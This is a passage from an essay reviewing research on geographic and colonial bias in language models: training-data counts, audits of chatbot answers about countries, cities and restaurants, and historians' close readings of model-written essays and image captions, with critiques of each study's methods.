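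*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) found a similar link for 110 cultures. The more documents mentioned a culture, the more of its foods and clothing the model tended to have memorised, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the cultures, but an item of clothing for only 45.

Regional gaps have also persisted, though they don't all follow colonial lines. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for factual lists, models of all families and sizes did worst on Africa and Asia and best on the Americas and Europe. Most scored higher on South America than on any other region outside the United States, although the South American sample was small. In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) found a gap of twelve percentage points between the best- and least-known of the 13 regions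 of mainland France and Corsica. They suspect uneven training data but did not count it, and the questions for some regions may have been harder.

In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) tested eight open chat models on questions combining time and place and found no clear link between region and performance. This is consistent with the link between performance and how often a place is named, because every region has both famous and obscure places.

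The most informative recent test asked the same questions about different countries. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, put 100 questions about official statistics, such as the fertility rate, to eight models. Speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote them, and the team asked each one about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average accuracy was:

| Country asked about | Question in English | Question in Yorùbá |
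|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11% |

The strongest models scored between 66 and 79 per cent on the two Western countries, but none exceeded 31 per cent on Nigeria in any language. Two small models adapted to Nigerian languages did no better. Letting the models answer Nigerian-language questions in English hardly helped, so most failures were probably due to missing knowledge.

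Afolabi and colleagues argue that online prominence cannot explain Nigeria's low score, because the United States is far more prominent than the United Kingdom but scored about the same. Statistics about both of those countries appear in a great many texts, so the comparison is weak evidence about statistics that appear in only a handful.

A more serious problem is that 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey, whose final report appeared in 2025. Some models may have finished training before they could learn much from it. Afolabi and colleagues reply that accuracy on questions from Nigeria's 2006 census was only 9 per cent, but their notes on sources list just three such questions.

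Their second experiment is less exposed to this problem. They put 6,689 English questions about all 54 African countries to Claude Opus 5, which answered 98 per cent correctly on politics, 96 per cent on culture and 26 per cent on statistics. The strongest models can now answer questions about African capitals, leaders and landmarks, contrary to what the older studies might suggest, but they still lack detailed facts. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that this is because the figures, though public, are in tables inside PDF reports, while training corpora consist mainly of prose. If they are right, a model could be trained on thousands of articles about Nigeria and still get its fertility rate wrong.

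### Income, internet use and news

Frequently mentioned countries differ from others in many ways, any of which could affect a model's accuracy. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) counted countries in the captions of two large image datasets. The counts correlated with the size of a country's economy at 0.84 in Re-LAION2B-en and 0.81 in DataComp1B. In DataComp1B, they correlated less strongly with a country's number of internet users (0.35) and its population (0.32).

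Models are also more accurate about richer countries. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) reports that *WorldBench*, a 2024 test of facts about countries, found more errors for countries with lower incomes. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide* (2026) found smaller errors for richer countries and for those where more people use the internet. Depending on the model, income per person explained 11 to 27 per cent of the variation in error, and internet use explained 8 to 24 per cent.

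Statisticians can estimate how much of a correlation remains after they account for a third factor. With *m* for mentions, *a* for accuracy and *g* for the size of the economy, the formula is:

remaining correlation = (*r*ₘₐ − *r*ₘg × *r*gₐ) ÷ √((1 − *r*ₘg²) × (1 − *r*gₐ²))

Suppose accuracy had a correlation of 0.60 with mentions and 0.55 with the economy, and mentions and the economy had a correlation of 0.84, as in the Re-LAION2B-en captions. Controlling for the economy would then halve the correlation between accuracy and mentions, to 0.30.

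That result would not prove that mentions matter only half as much. A rich country has more publishers and websites, so wealth may improve a model's accuracy by producing more text. Accounting for wealth would then remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. But wealth can also affect accuracy in other ways, for example if richer countries have better statistics to test against. An experiment that changes the training text can separate these effects, which correlations between countries cannot do.

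A war can produce thousands of news reports that repeat the same few facts about a country, so mentions of the country increase much faster than the range of facts a model could learn about it.

A model can answer a question about a place correctly because the place is named often, without having learned the relevant fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of an OLMo model and found a correlation of 0.62 between mentions and land area. A model asked which of two countries is larger could therefore often be right by choosing the one mentioned more.

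### What a count leaves out

All these counts weigh every mention equally, whoever wrote it. Hunter's entry on Sirmur and Spivak's essay on its rani would both add to the total for "Sirmur", and a search for the modern spelling "Sirmaur" would probably miss both. Adding enough gazetteers to double the count might improve a model's answers about villages and crops, but it might also make the model repeat the official account of the events of 1815 more confidently.

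In modern web text, counting how often a place is named also fails to separate local accounts from foreign ones. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, two widely used training corpora. A report on Kenya by another government's news service adds as much to the count of mentions of Kenya as one by a reporter in Nairobi.

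Counting mentions can also mislead about who is harmed. Liu and colleagues cite research on accounts of colonial history that leave out the colonising states. A count would show too few mentions of the coloniser, but the omission harms Indigenous communities, who may then appear responsible for what others did to them.

Developers could keep some information about who produced each text. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on news articles and left each article's web address in the text. The models became better at adapting their answers to the country in the question, and the address alone accounted for most of the improvement. For a scanned book, the web address usually identifies only the library or archive that hosts the file. Developers would have to add the author, date and place of publication from the title page, which standard cleaning software often removes.

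## Audits of what chatbots say about places

Because an audit needs only a finished model's answers, researchers can study commercial chatbots whose makers keep the training data secret.

In an early audit, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) had models rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9. Each prompt gave a place's coordinates, address and a list of nearby places. They compared the ratings with real data using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the places in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The models did well on factual topics, with correlations as high as 0.89 for average temperature.

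The researchers then asked the models how attractive, moral or intelligent each place's residents were. They argued that an unbiased model would give every place the same rating, rate at random or refuse. The ratings correlated with infant survival, a rough measure of living standards, at up to 0.70. Models consistently rated people in Africa as less attractive than people in Europe.

The bias score has three parts:

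bias = rank correlation with infant survival × average distance of the ratings from their mean × (share of questions answered)²

A model with a correlation of 0.6 and an average distance of 1.0 gets a bias score of 0.6 if it always answers, but 0.15 if it refuses half the time. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was much less biased than Google's Gemini Pro.

### Twenty million choices between two places

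Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, carried out a far larger audit. Between March and May 2025 they sent 20.3 million questions through OpenAI's API to GPT-4o-mini, which cost a twentieth as much as the larger GPT-4o. They compared the two models on only one question, which country is friendlier to LGBTQ+ people, and the models' choices differed in about 3 per cent of cases.

Every question had the same form, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" There were 311 comparisons, on subjects from bread and music to corruption and which people are smellier. The places were:

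| Scale | Places |
|---|---|
| Countries | 197 |
| States | 50 in the United States, 27 in Brazil |
| Cities | 91 in the United States, 79 in the United Kingdom |
| Neighbourhoods | 73 in New York, 51 in London, 38 in Rio de Janeiro |

The model sometimes favoured whichever place came first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. With 197 countries, each comparison took 38,612 questions (197 × 196). A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model chose the other place both times. If the two answers disagreed, neither place's score changed. A country's total could therefore range from −196 to 196.

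ChatGPT usually ranked rich countries higher. According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, it tended to favour American, western European and some East Asian places when asked which was happier, smarter, more innovative or better. Chad came last for "smarter", and Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries to rank above the middle. Within Brazil, São Paulo ranked high and the northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão ranked low. In London, New York and Rio, the model rated people as more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or wealthy residents.

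Some rankings broke the pattern. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", and Nigeria ranked high for music. India, a former colony, was in the top group for "smarter".

The audit covers places smaller than a country only in the United States, Britain and Brazil, so it has no result for Sirmur or Nahan. A country's rank may be a poor guide to how a model describes a small town there.

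### "You have to pick one"

When the researchers asked the ordinary ChatGPT website for the best country in the world, it listed several criteria and a few countries for each. For the audit, they added an instruction to reply with only a place name, ending with "You have to pick one". This made millions of answers easy to count, but it removed the qualifications that a user would normally see.

It also hid how strongly the model preferred one answer. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0.1. If a model gives one of two answers a probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at a temperature *T* the probability becomes:

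*p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

At a temperature of 0.1, a model with a mild preference of 60 per cent for one answer chooses it 98 per cent of the time. A country that the model slightly preferred in every comparison would therefore get almost the same score as one it overwhelmingly preferred. The low temperature also helps to explain why repeating a question gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time, so this consistency is weak evidence of a firm preference.

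The preferences were also sometimes inconsistent. A model could choose A over B and B over C, but then C over A. The final ranking therefore summarises which populations the model tended to choose, rather than measuring how clever or friendly the model rates each population.

About 16 per cent of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. The share was highest for insulting traits such as ugliness, stupidity and laziness, and lowest for subjects such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that this pattern comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which people rate a model's answers. However, the figure combines refusals with cases where the model changed its answer when the order of the countries changed, so it doesn't show how often the model declined to judge.

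Forcing a model to choose can still be justified, because many programs built on these models require one-word answers and a hidden preference could influence a longer answer that looks balanced. Manvi and colleagues found signs of bias in the probabilities behind a model's ratings even when the ratings hardly varied. But the rankings do not show how often ChatGPT says anything about the intelligence of Chad's people when someone asks an ordinary question about the country.

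### Five names for bias

The researchers sort what they saw into five kinds of bias:

| Bias | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model favours places with plenty of easily collected text, especially in English | France comes first for bread, while countries with less famous breads, such as kisra, rank low |
| Pattern | The model repeats common pairings of words as if they were evidence | Countries that websites often call clever rank as "smarter" |
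| Averaging | The model reduces many different accounts to one widely accepted idea | Iran comes first for poetry because of the fame of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | The model repeats a familiar cliché | Costa Rica has the best "vibes", probably because of its slogan "pura vida" |
| Proxy | The model substitutes something countable for a quality that is hard to measure | Israel and the United States, with their many start-ups, rank high for entrepreneurial spirit |

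These explanations are plausible, but the audit did not test them. Kerche and colleagues identified the five types by studying the maps and rankings, and they call their discussion interpretive. They did not check, for example, whether a country's rank for entrepreneurial spirit follows its venture capital per person, or whether its rank for bread follows how often English text mentions it.

The types can also explain opposite results. The researchers suggest that a shortage of text put Western Sahara at the bottom for musicians, but that a shortage of varied text helped put Iran at the top for poetry. Iran may rank so high simply because readers far beyond its borders have admired Persian poetry for centuries.

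### Is the bias permanent?

Kerche and colleagues argue that bias is intrinsic to generative AI and cannot be corrected like an ordinary fault. Models learn from text that reflects centuries of unequal power over who could publish, and adding data or adjusting a fairness score does not change that history.

It is hard to dispute that every collection of texts reflects a point of view, or that there is no correct answer to which country has better vibes. The claim that correction cannot work is much stronger. The audit could not establish it, because it covered one model over three months and the researchers did not try to correct anything.

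Evidence suggests that developers can change what users see. Bias scores differed widely between the models that Manvi and colleagues tested. If human feedback caused the refusals in the larger audit, OpenAI had already made its model less likely to rank nations by stupidity. In the experiment on erased countries, a small amount of extra training made GPT-2 name those countries far more often.

Such training spares the user an insult even if, as the researchers could reply, it only hides the bias. A model that refuses to compare two peoples' intelligence may still give a character from one of them a worse job in a story, which is a good reason to test stories too. The researchers recommend paying communities to digitise local archives and giving more weight to local sources, though they expect such steps "at best" to reduce harm.

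### Looking at a street without a point of view

*The silicon gaze* asked models to compare named places. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whose view a model's answers reflect when the prompt doesn't specify one.

They showed 3,000 street photographs from around the world to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model described every scene eight times, once with a neutral prompt and once in the cultural context of each of seven world regions. Another program turned the 72,000 descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which made it possible to measure how far each regional description was from the neutral one:

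distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average distance from neutral was 0.134 for the European and North American prompt, about 23 per cent less than the 0.174 for the other six. When the models instead scored the scenes for qualities such as safety, wealth and beauty, the European and North American prompt again changed the scores least, and the sub-Saharan African prompt changed them most.

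This supports the idea that the neutral description is closest to a Western one. But the distance also depends on how the model imitates the perspective it is assigned. A prompt about sub-Saharan Africa may lead it to add remarks about markets or dust that few Africans would make, and such stereotypes would increase the distance. All the descriptions were in English, which may make the neutral version more like those for English-speaking countries. Oceania, which includes Australia and New Zealand, was one of the two regions furthest from neutral in the written descriptions, although those two countries were close to neutral in the scores when regions were divided more finely.

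The team also compared the models' descriptions with those volunteers had written for 1,000 photographs on Geograph, a website where volunteers photograph and describe every square kilometre of Britain and Ireland. Asking for a British view moved the models' descriptions closer to the volunteers', but only slightly, by 0.005 to 0.016. The volunteers' texts varied far more, with an average distance from the centre of the group of 0.734, compared with about 0.4 for the models. The models' tone was also much more positive, averaging between 0.823 and 0.975 on a scale where 1 is entirely positive, compared with 0.387 for the volunteers.

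The researchers also checked whether the models reproduced known differences in how people of different sexes, ages and countries judge street scenes. In 81.7 per cent of cases, the models produced the same judgement for every group. The study's design may partly explain this, because the prompts described for the scoring task mention regions but not sexes or ages.

People seem to notice the difference between knowing about a place and living there. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), participants often felt that a model's answers about a place were "researched" and lacked a resident's personal anecdotes.

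### What residents know

Two of those researchers, Gao and Thebault-Spieker, later tested local knowledge directly in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (2026), using more than 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media.

Models did better on cities than on rural areas when the questions came from local news, but they did worse on densely populated areas when the questions came from social media, because slang and tangled conversations there made the material harder. They handled concrete questions about a place's physical aspects better than questions about relationships between residents or about local culture and ways of thinking. They also did poorly on census figures.

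*LocalBench*, a related benchmark (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. The census questions required figures such as a county's median household income, and answers within 2 per cent counted as correct. Without web search, the best model correctly answered 52.5 per cent of the questions from news and social media, but only 12.8 per cent of the numerical ones. One of the weakest, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 22.9 and 3.1 per cent.

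The gap of about 40 points between words and numbers fits the finding that Claude Opus 5 was accurate on Africa's leaders and landmarks but not on its statistics. The gap does not measure how much of residents' knowledge is missing, since few people could give their county's median income to within 2 per cent. The questions about news and social media come closer to measuring this, but an OpenAI model wrote them from the source texts, so they test what somebody had already posted or published.

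*LocalBench* uses only English sources, so it leaves out knowledge that Indigenous and immigrant communities express in other languages, as Gao and colleagues point out. A model could therefore score 100 per cent without having learned anything that is expressed only in Navajo.

### Restaurants that newer models invent or ignore

Most of these audits tested models from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, included two newer ones, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, among the five they tested. They asked each model to recommend ten restaurants in each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco, and repeated each request for 320 imaginary users of different ages, incomes and sexes, including both locals and tourists.

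| Model | Recommended restaurants that could not be matched to a real one | Real restaurants never recommended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% | 90.4% |

The newer models invent fewer restaurants, but almost a quarter of those they name still seem not to exist. Invented restaurants were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer online reviews and fewer graduates. With these factors held constant, they were also slightly more common in richer neighbourhoods.

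The figures in the last column look worse than they are because the number of recommendations is limited. With 320 users and ten recommendations each, a model can name at most 3,200 restaurants per neighbourhood, while the reference list includes every place to eat within five kilometres. If that list had 8,000 places, at least 60 per cent would go unmentioned even if the model never repeated itself.

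A second experiment avoided this problem by giving each model a list of 100 real restaurants and telling it to choose ten. Invented restaurants almost disappeared, but on average 41.5 per cent of the restaurants on a list were not chosen for any of the 320 users. If the models had picked at random, every restaurant would almost certainly have been chosen at least once. All five models left out the same 18.8 per cent of restaurants, about nine times the share expected if their omissions had been independent.

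A restaurant's number of Yelp reviews was a much better predictor of whether a model would choose it than its average rating was. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing information explains the models' inventions but not all of their omissions. Users want recommendations to be somewhat selective, and these models favoured independent restaurants over chains. But if the finding about omissions holds for other subjects, adding a little-known town to a model's sources will not guarantee that the model will mention it.

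### Does web search help?

Web search might seem an easy way to close a coverage gap, but the results so far are mixed. *LocalBench* compared two models with and without search:

| Questions and model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| News and social media, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| News and social media, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% |
| Census figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% | 12.8% |
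| Census figures, GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Gao and colleagues report that search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points, but that figure matches a comparison with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 43.2 per cent. Compared with the same model without search, the gain on questions from news and social media was 4.3 points. On the same questions, GPT-4.1's score fell by 11.4 points with search. It also answered fewer of them, but this explains little of the drop, because excluding the unanswered questions would raise its score only to about 38 per cent.

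Chen and colleagues tested search with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Search significantly reduced the number of invented restaurants in only two of the five cities, and in three cities the model left out even more real restaurants than it did without search. The model mostly did badly on the same neighbourhoods with and without search, with a correlation of 0.88 for inventions and 0.93 for omissions.

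Search also affects whose account a user gets. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) collected 1,901 news events from nine countries and sent questions about them to three search engines and four AI models with web search. For people searching from their own country in its language, 41.3 per cent of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. The domestic share was lower for all four AI models, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini) and 11.6 percentage points (Perplexity's Sonar).

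The search engines had therefore already filled most of the list with foreign news, and the AI models made the imbalance somewhat worse. The models are now old, and the study counted outlets without checking whether the answers were accurate. Domestic outlets may also be far from the events they cover. Journalists at a newspaper in Lima, for example, may know little about a village in the Peruvian Amazon. For Haiti, the study used French as the local language, although almost all Haitians speak Haitian Creole and only a minority speak French well. A search in Creole might have produced a very different list.

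The same paper cites an experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues in which Google search made Gemini slightly more accurate on questions about culture but also more likely to choose stereotyped answers.

### From empires to errors

The audits so far describe patterns without tracing them to a cause. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) tries to connect patterns to a cause by studying writing systems. Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether Adlam, a West African script, is written from right to left.

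The models answered correctly between 74.5 and 81.5 per cent of the time. In 172 of the 3,000 cases, all four gave the same wrong answer, usually by saying that a script had a feature it lacked. Their biases towards "yes" or "no" on particular features were also very similar, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. Because the companies build their models separately, Fukui concludes that the errors come from the text they all share.

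That is plausible, but 75 of the 172 shared errors concern a single question, whether a script had a religious use. Experts can disagree about this, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. The agreement between models remained when Fukui left the question out. Shared training text could explain it, but companies also use similar post-training methods, which could give their models the same habit of saying "yes".

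The link to empires comes from a separate analysis of how tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, handle 45 scripts. Fukui proposes that conquest reduced the number of people using a script, that fewer users produced less text online, and that tokenisers then handled the script less efficiently. The estimated effect of this whole chain is 0.292, but the more cautious of two 95 per cent confidence intervals runs from −0.044 to 0.667. Because that interval includes zero, Fukui calls the evidence suggestive. The analysis does not show that the models make more errors about scripts that empires suppressed.

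Fukui reports that Limbu, a script of the eastern Himalayas, takes 31.7 times as many tokens per character as English, and treats this as the difference in what users pay for the same message. But a Limbu character often combines a consonant and a vowel, so a message needs fewer characters than in English, and the difference in price should be smaller.

Adlam, the leading example, fits poorly with a theory about conquest. Two teenagers in Guinea invented the script in the 1980s, a generation after French rule had ended, so no empire suppressed it. How tokenisers treat it may have more to do with how new it is. Colonial rule could still matter indirectly, for instance by making French the language of Guinea's schools and government.

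### The part played by post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training gives more direct evidence about a cause. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Location Not Found*, using 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" They asked the questions in 12 languages without naming a country, and let the models answer freely instead of choosing from set options.

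For languages other than English, they calculated:

US bias = share of responses containing the American answer − share expected from the correct local answers

Across 32 models, about 50 per cent of responses gave the American answer, compared with an expected 26 per cent. Subtracting the expected share allows for coincidences, such as countries that use the same emergency number. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the American constitution.

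Where several countries share a language, the models favoured some over others. In French, they gave France's answers too often and those of Haiti, Congo and Mali too rarely, which looks colonial. In English, however, they neglected Australia and New Zealand as well as South Africa. Population accounts for part of the pattern, with its logarithm explaining 41 per cent of the variation.

The researchers then compared pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions, a common form of post-training. In every model family tested, US bias was higher after this training, while the imbalance between countries that share a language tended to fall. One reason for the higher US bias is that the trained models listed more answers. A model asked in Korean for the international phone code might give the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan, which counts towards US bias even though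 Korea's code is included. The increase in the number of answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias.

The United States is repeatedly the extra example in such lists, which users may find harmless or even helpful. In 6.5 per cent of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. Post-training can therefore add to this pattern, and an audit of the finished chatbot might wrongly attribute all of it to the training text.

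No comparable audit has isolated the effect of books. Kerche and colleagues trace the unequal treatment of places to the gazetteers and atlases that imperial capitals once produced, but they cannot test that link with their 20 million answers. Chad's low rank for intelligence could come from colonial handbooks, recent news about war and poverty, development statistics, or a combination of these. Asking talkie, the model trained on English print from before 1931, and its twin trained on modern web pages to make the same country comparisons would help separate the effect of old print from that of the modern web. But most of the 197 countries, including Chad, were not yet independent in 1930, and the prompts would have to call many of them by the names their rulers used.

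## Historians' and anthropologists' readings of model answers

Someone who knows a country has to read a model's longer answers closely to judge how they present the country's history and what they leave out. The country's rank in an audit is little help with this. Historians and anthropologists have read only a few models' answers this way, but their case studies are the most direct evidence on colonial perspective.

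A single clear example proves that a pattern can occur and shows what form it takes. It doesn't show how common the pattern is, and finding no example proves little. If a share *p* of a model's answers are colonial in tone, a reader of *n* answers may still miss all of them:

chance of finding none = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one in seven of a model's answers has a particular problem, a historian who reads 20 answers has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no examples of it. A historian who finds nothing wrong in 20 answers therefore can't rule out a problem that common. Close reading also can't establish a cause, because the same phrase could come from an old book, a modern website or the question itself.

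### Essays on Bechuanaland and the Maa

In *Decolonizing LLMs Through Analysis of Land Treaty Literature and History*, Wisnicki and Wahu-Mũchiri (2024) tried to find the colonial limitations of chatbots and work around them. Wisnicki, a scholar at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and three of Anthropic's Claude 3 models in February and March 2024, in discussion with Wahu-Mũchiri. Newer versions had surpassed the best of these models before the work was published, so the results are now a historical record.

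In the first experiment, Claude 3 Opus wrote two essays from the researchers' outlines. One was about Bechuanaland, which became a British protectorate in 1885 and gained independence as Botswana in 1966. The other was about the Maa, a group of East African peoples that includes the Maasai, and their land agreements with Britain in 1904 and 1911. The researchers told the model to favour an African perspective, look for scholarship by African authors, and discuss how biases in its training data limited it.

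Claude could not supply a study by a southern African author on how the people of Bechuanaland received the protectorate. It recommended leaving that section out, and the finished essay instead has a section on the shortage of sources from the Tswana, the largest group in Botswana. For the Maa essay, it found no work by a Maa or East African author on Victorian views of the Maa. When it could not tell where an author came from, it went by whether they held a post at a university in the region.

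These replies are weak evidence of a coverage gap. A model cannot search its training data, so "unable to find" means only that it did not recall a suitable title. The instructions given to Claude had also described the data as biased, so an admission of bias was the expected answer.

The omissions in the Bechuanaland essay are better evidence. It presents Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, as a product of colonial education and credits the protectorate with laying the foundation for the country's later success, but it doesn't mention that Britain kept Khama in exile from 1950 to 1956 because he had married a white Englishwoman. This resembles Hunter's silence about the rani of Sirmur, but missing text probably doesn't explain it, because the exile is one of the best-known episodes in Botswana's history. The human outline may have contributed to the essay's colonial framing, since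 five of the outline's eight headings mention the protectorate.

Other mistakes have little to do with perspective. The essay gives the discovery of gold on the Witwatersrand as a reason for declaring the protectorate in 1885, then dates the discovery to 1886. It also cites a page in a reference book for the claim that South Africa absorbed the Tuli Block, a strip of farmland on the border, in 1966, but the Tuli Block is still in Botswana. Wisnicki had used Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, to check that the cited works existed, but that doesn't show whether they support the essay's claims.

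The outline for the Maa essay required a connection between animal fables, land and Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president. Claude responded with the Kikuyu belief that their god had given them their land, and called this a famous example of the fable tradition, though it has no animals in it. Claude cited the right book, Kenyatta's *Facing Mount Kenya*, but missed the fable in it that a specialist would have looked for. In that fable, an elephant asks a man for shelter and takes over his hut, which satirises how the British took land.

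Wisnicki and Wahu-Mũchiri call the essays admirable on a first reading and say they lacked time for a detailed analysis. They also published Wahu-Mũchiri's own essay on the Maa so readers can compare it with Claude's.

### A film about Khama

The second experiment started from a colonial record of meetings in April and May 1885 between the British commissioner Charles Warren and three Tswana leaders, Gaseitsiwe, Sechele and Khama III (Seretse Khama's grandfather). British officials made the record for their own use. Wisnicki asked GPT-4 and Claude to turn it into the outline of a film by a southern African director, then had each model criticise, rewrite and expand its outline.

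GPT-4 gave each leader a scene but opened the first act with Warren's moral doubts and ended the story with him walking thoughtfully through a village. Claude made Khama the hero, which the researchers considered a clear improvement, but its story moved further from the document with each rewrite. It invented a loyal young warrior called Lesedi and added a final act in which British soldiers refuse to fire on Khama's peaceful protest. Warren then arrives, admits that Khama is right and orders the settlers to leave.

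The African leader is now at the centre, but the crisis still ends because a British officer has a change of heart. In the outline, Khama also treats the protectorate as a disaster and signs under pressure, whereas Claude's own essay described him as one of three chiefs who had lobbied for British protection. At the end of the film Khama hands power to Lesedi, although the real Khama ruled until his death in 1923.

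### A timeline without dates

For the third experiment, Wisnicki had Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest of the Claude 3 models, write a history of the region between 1850 and 1880 that barely acknowledged Europe. The model began with a timeline, which it repeatedly criticised and revised. Its first critique objected to the attention given to missionaries and diamonds, and to words such as "kingdoms" that might impose Western political ideas. The entry on Khama's reforms shows how the text changed:

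| Version | How it presents the reforms |
|---|---|
| First | In 1871 a chief abolishes slavery and restricts alcohol to strengthen his kingdom and resist European influence |
| Second to last | In 1871 "Leader Khama" does so to strengthen "our community" and assert sovereignty over ancestral lands |
| Last | At no stated date, leaders act as guardians of ancestral wisdom, and European influence does not drive their reforms |

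The critiques changed the narrator and the vocabulary but did not correct the factual errors. Khama first became chief in 1872, so the date of 1871 is wrong. The second-to-last version also dates the missionary Robert Moffat's arrival and the founding of his mission at Kuruman to 1857, about three decades too late. Both errors disappeared from the last version only because it has no dates, which makes the account harder to check but not more accurate.

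The last version also leaves out Khama's own faith. He was a committed Christian, which was one reason he campaigned against alcohol. By treating Christianity as a passing foreign breeze, the text removes an African ruler's own choice along with the Europeans. It also gives women and young people an equal voice in the *kgotla*, the community assembly, though men dominated these meetings in the nineteenth century.

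Wisnicki and Wahu-Mũchiri were impressed that the last timeline used Tswana concepts to organise the history. Some of these are real, such as *pula* (rain). But the model translates "Malobedu", the word in the timeline's title, as "the eternal cycle", which seems to misuse the name of the Lobedu, a people in northern South Africa. Wisnicki had told the model to use its powers of "dreaming and hallucinating" at this stage, so some invention was to be expected. He had earlier told it to avoid modern language, but the timeline refers to the "inviolable rights of indigenous peoples". The researchers acknowledge that such anachronisms remained a problem.

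They describe their prompts but do not publish them in full, because they believe work with language models cannot be reproduced. A model's answers vary by chance, users edit and regenerate them, and companies keep changing the models. These are good reasons not to expect the same essay twice, but a researcher could still run a published prompt 100 times and count how many essays omit Seretse Khama's exile.

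Such counts are especially necessary because Wisnicki revised each prompt in the first two experiments until it produced the result he wanted. The published texts therefore show what a determined expert could get from the models rather than what they usually wrote. The project also includes no essays written without the special instructions, so readers cannot tell how much the instructions helped. The researchers call their results "not definitive but indicative" and recommend that people with roots in the region review them.

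### Captions for photographs of human zoos

From the 1870s, organisers in Europe and the United States put colonised people on show in zoos, parks and world's fairs, often in mock villages. Belgium held its last such "human zoo" in 1958. *'We can see a savage'* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, *AI & Society*, 2025) tested whether AI descriptions of photographs of these shows would repeat the organisers' view.

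In July 2024 the researchers submitted 134 photographs to version 6 of Midjourney, an image generator that can also describe images. They had deliberately chosen photographs that were common online, which the model had probably seen in training. Midjourney's filters blocked 34, and 60 of the remaining 100 showed people from Africa. The researchers generated 20 captions per photograph for counting and more for close reading, 3,839 in all.

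The team agreed on five categories of harm, and Alenichev did the coding. A caption could belong to several categories:

| Category | Share of 2,000 captions | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | 54.5% | Naming the wrong people, calling traditional clothes rags, or presenting the exhibition as a happy event |
| Essentialism | 41.6% | Reducing people to broad labels such as "tribal" or "traditional" |
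| Othering | 28.4% | Making people seem primitive, exotic or violent |
| Infantilisation | 26.8% | Calling adults children, or describing captives as playing and smiling |
| Dehumanisation | 11.1% | Describing people as animals, objects or supernatural creatures |

The paper does not give the share of captions with any harm at all, but its counts set a minimum. The five categories add up to 3,246 cases, and 202 captions belonged to at least three. The fewest captions would be affected if all 202 belonged to all five categories and every other harmful caption belonged to two:

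202 + (3,246 − 202 × 5) ÷ 2 = 1,320

If each category counts at most once per caption, at least 66 per cent of the captions contained something that Alenichev coded as harmful.

Some captions were shockingly wrong. One described a Congolese man locked in a cage with a monkey as an "African American chimpanzee". Others described six Congolese adults, whom a hunter had brought to London in 1905, as children with their teacher. A caption for a photograph from Brussels, in which a white crowd feeds a Congolese girl over a fence, called the scene one of inclusivity. Another misidentified the director of Berlin Zoo as Robert E. Lee, the American Confederate general.

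The percentages are harder to interpret than the examples, because they combine slurs with words such as "traditional" that museums also use. Alenichev and colleagues acknowledge that the coding is subjective, especially for othering and infantilisation, and they report no independent check by a second coder. In a summary for the public, they write that the captions "consistently" took a colonial perspective. That is too strong for dehumanisation, which they found in one caption in nine.

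The study also has no comparison photographs. Midjourney described some of the people as a "zucchini warrior" and "a great cucumber", which suggests that it sometimes simply failed to make out old pictures. A comparison with photographs of European villagers from the same decades would help to separate poor eyesight from prejudice:

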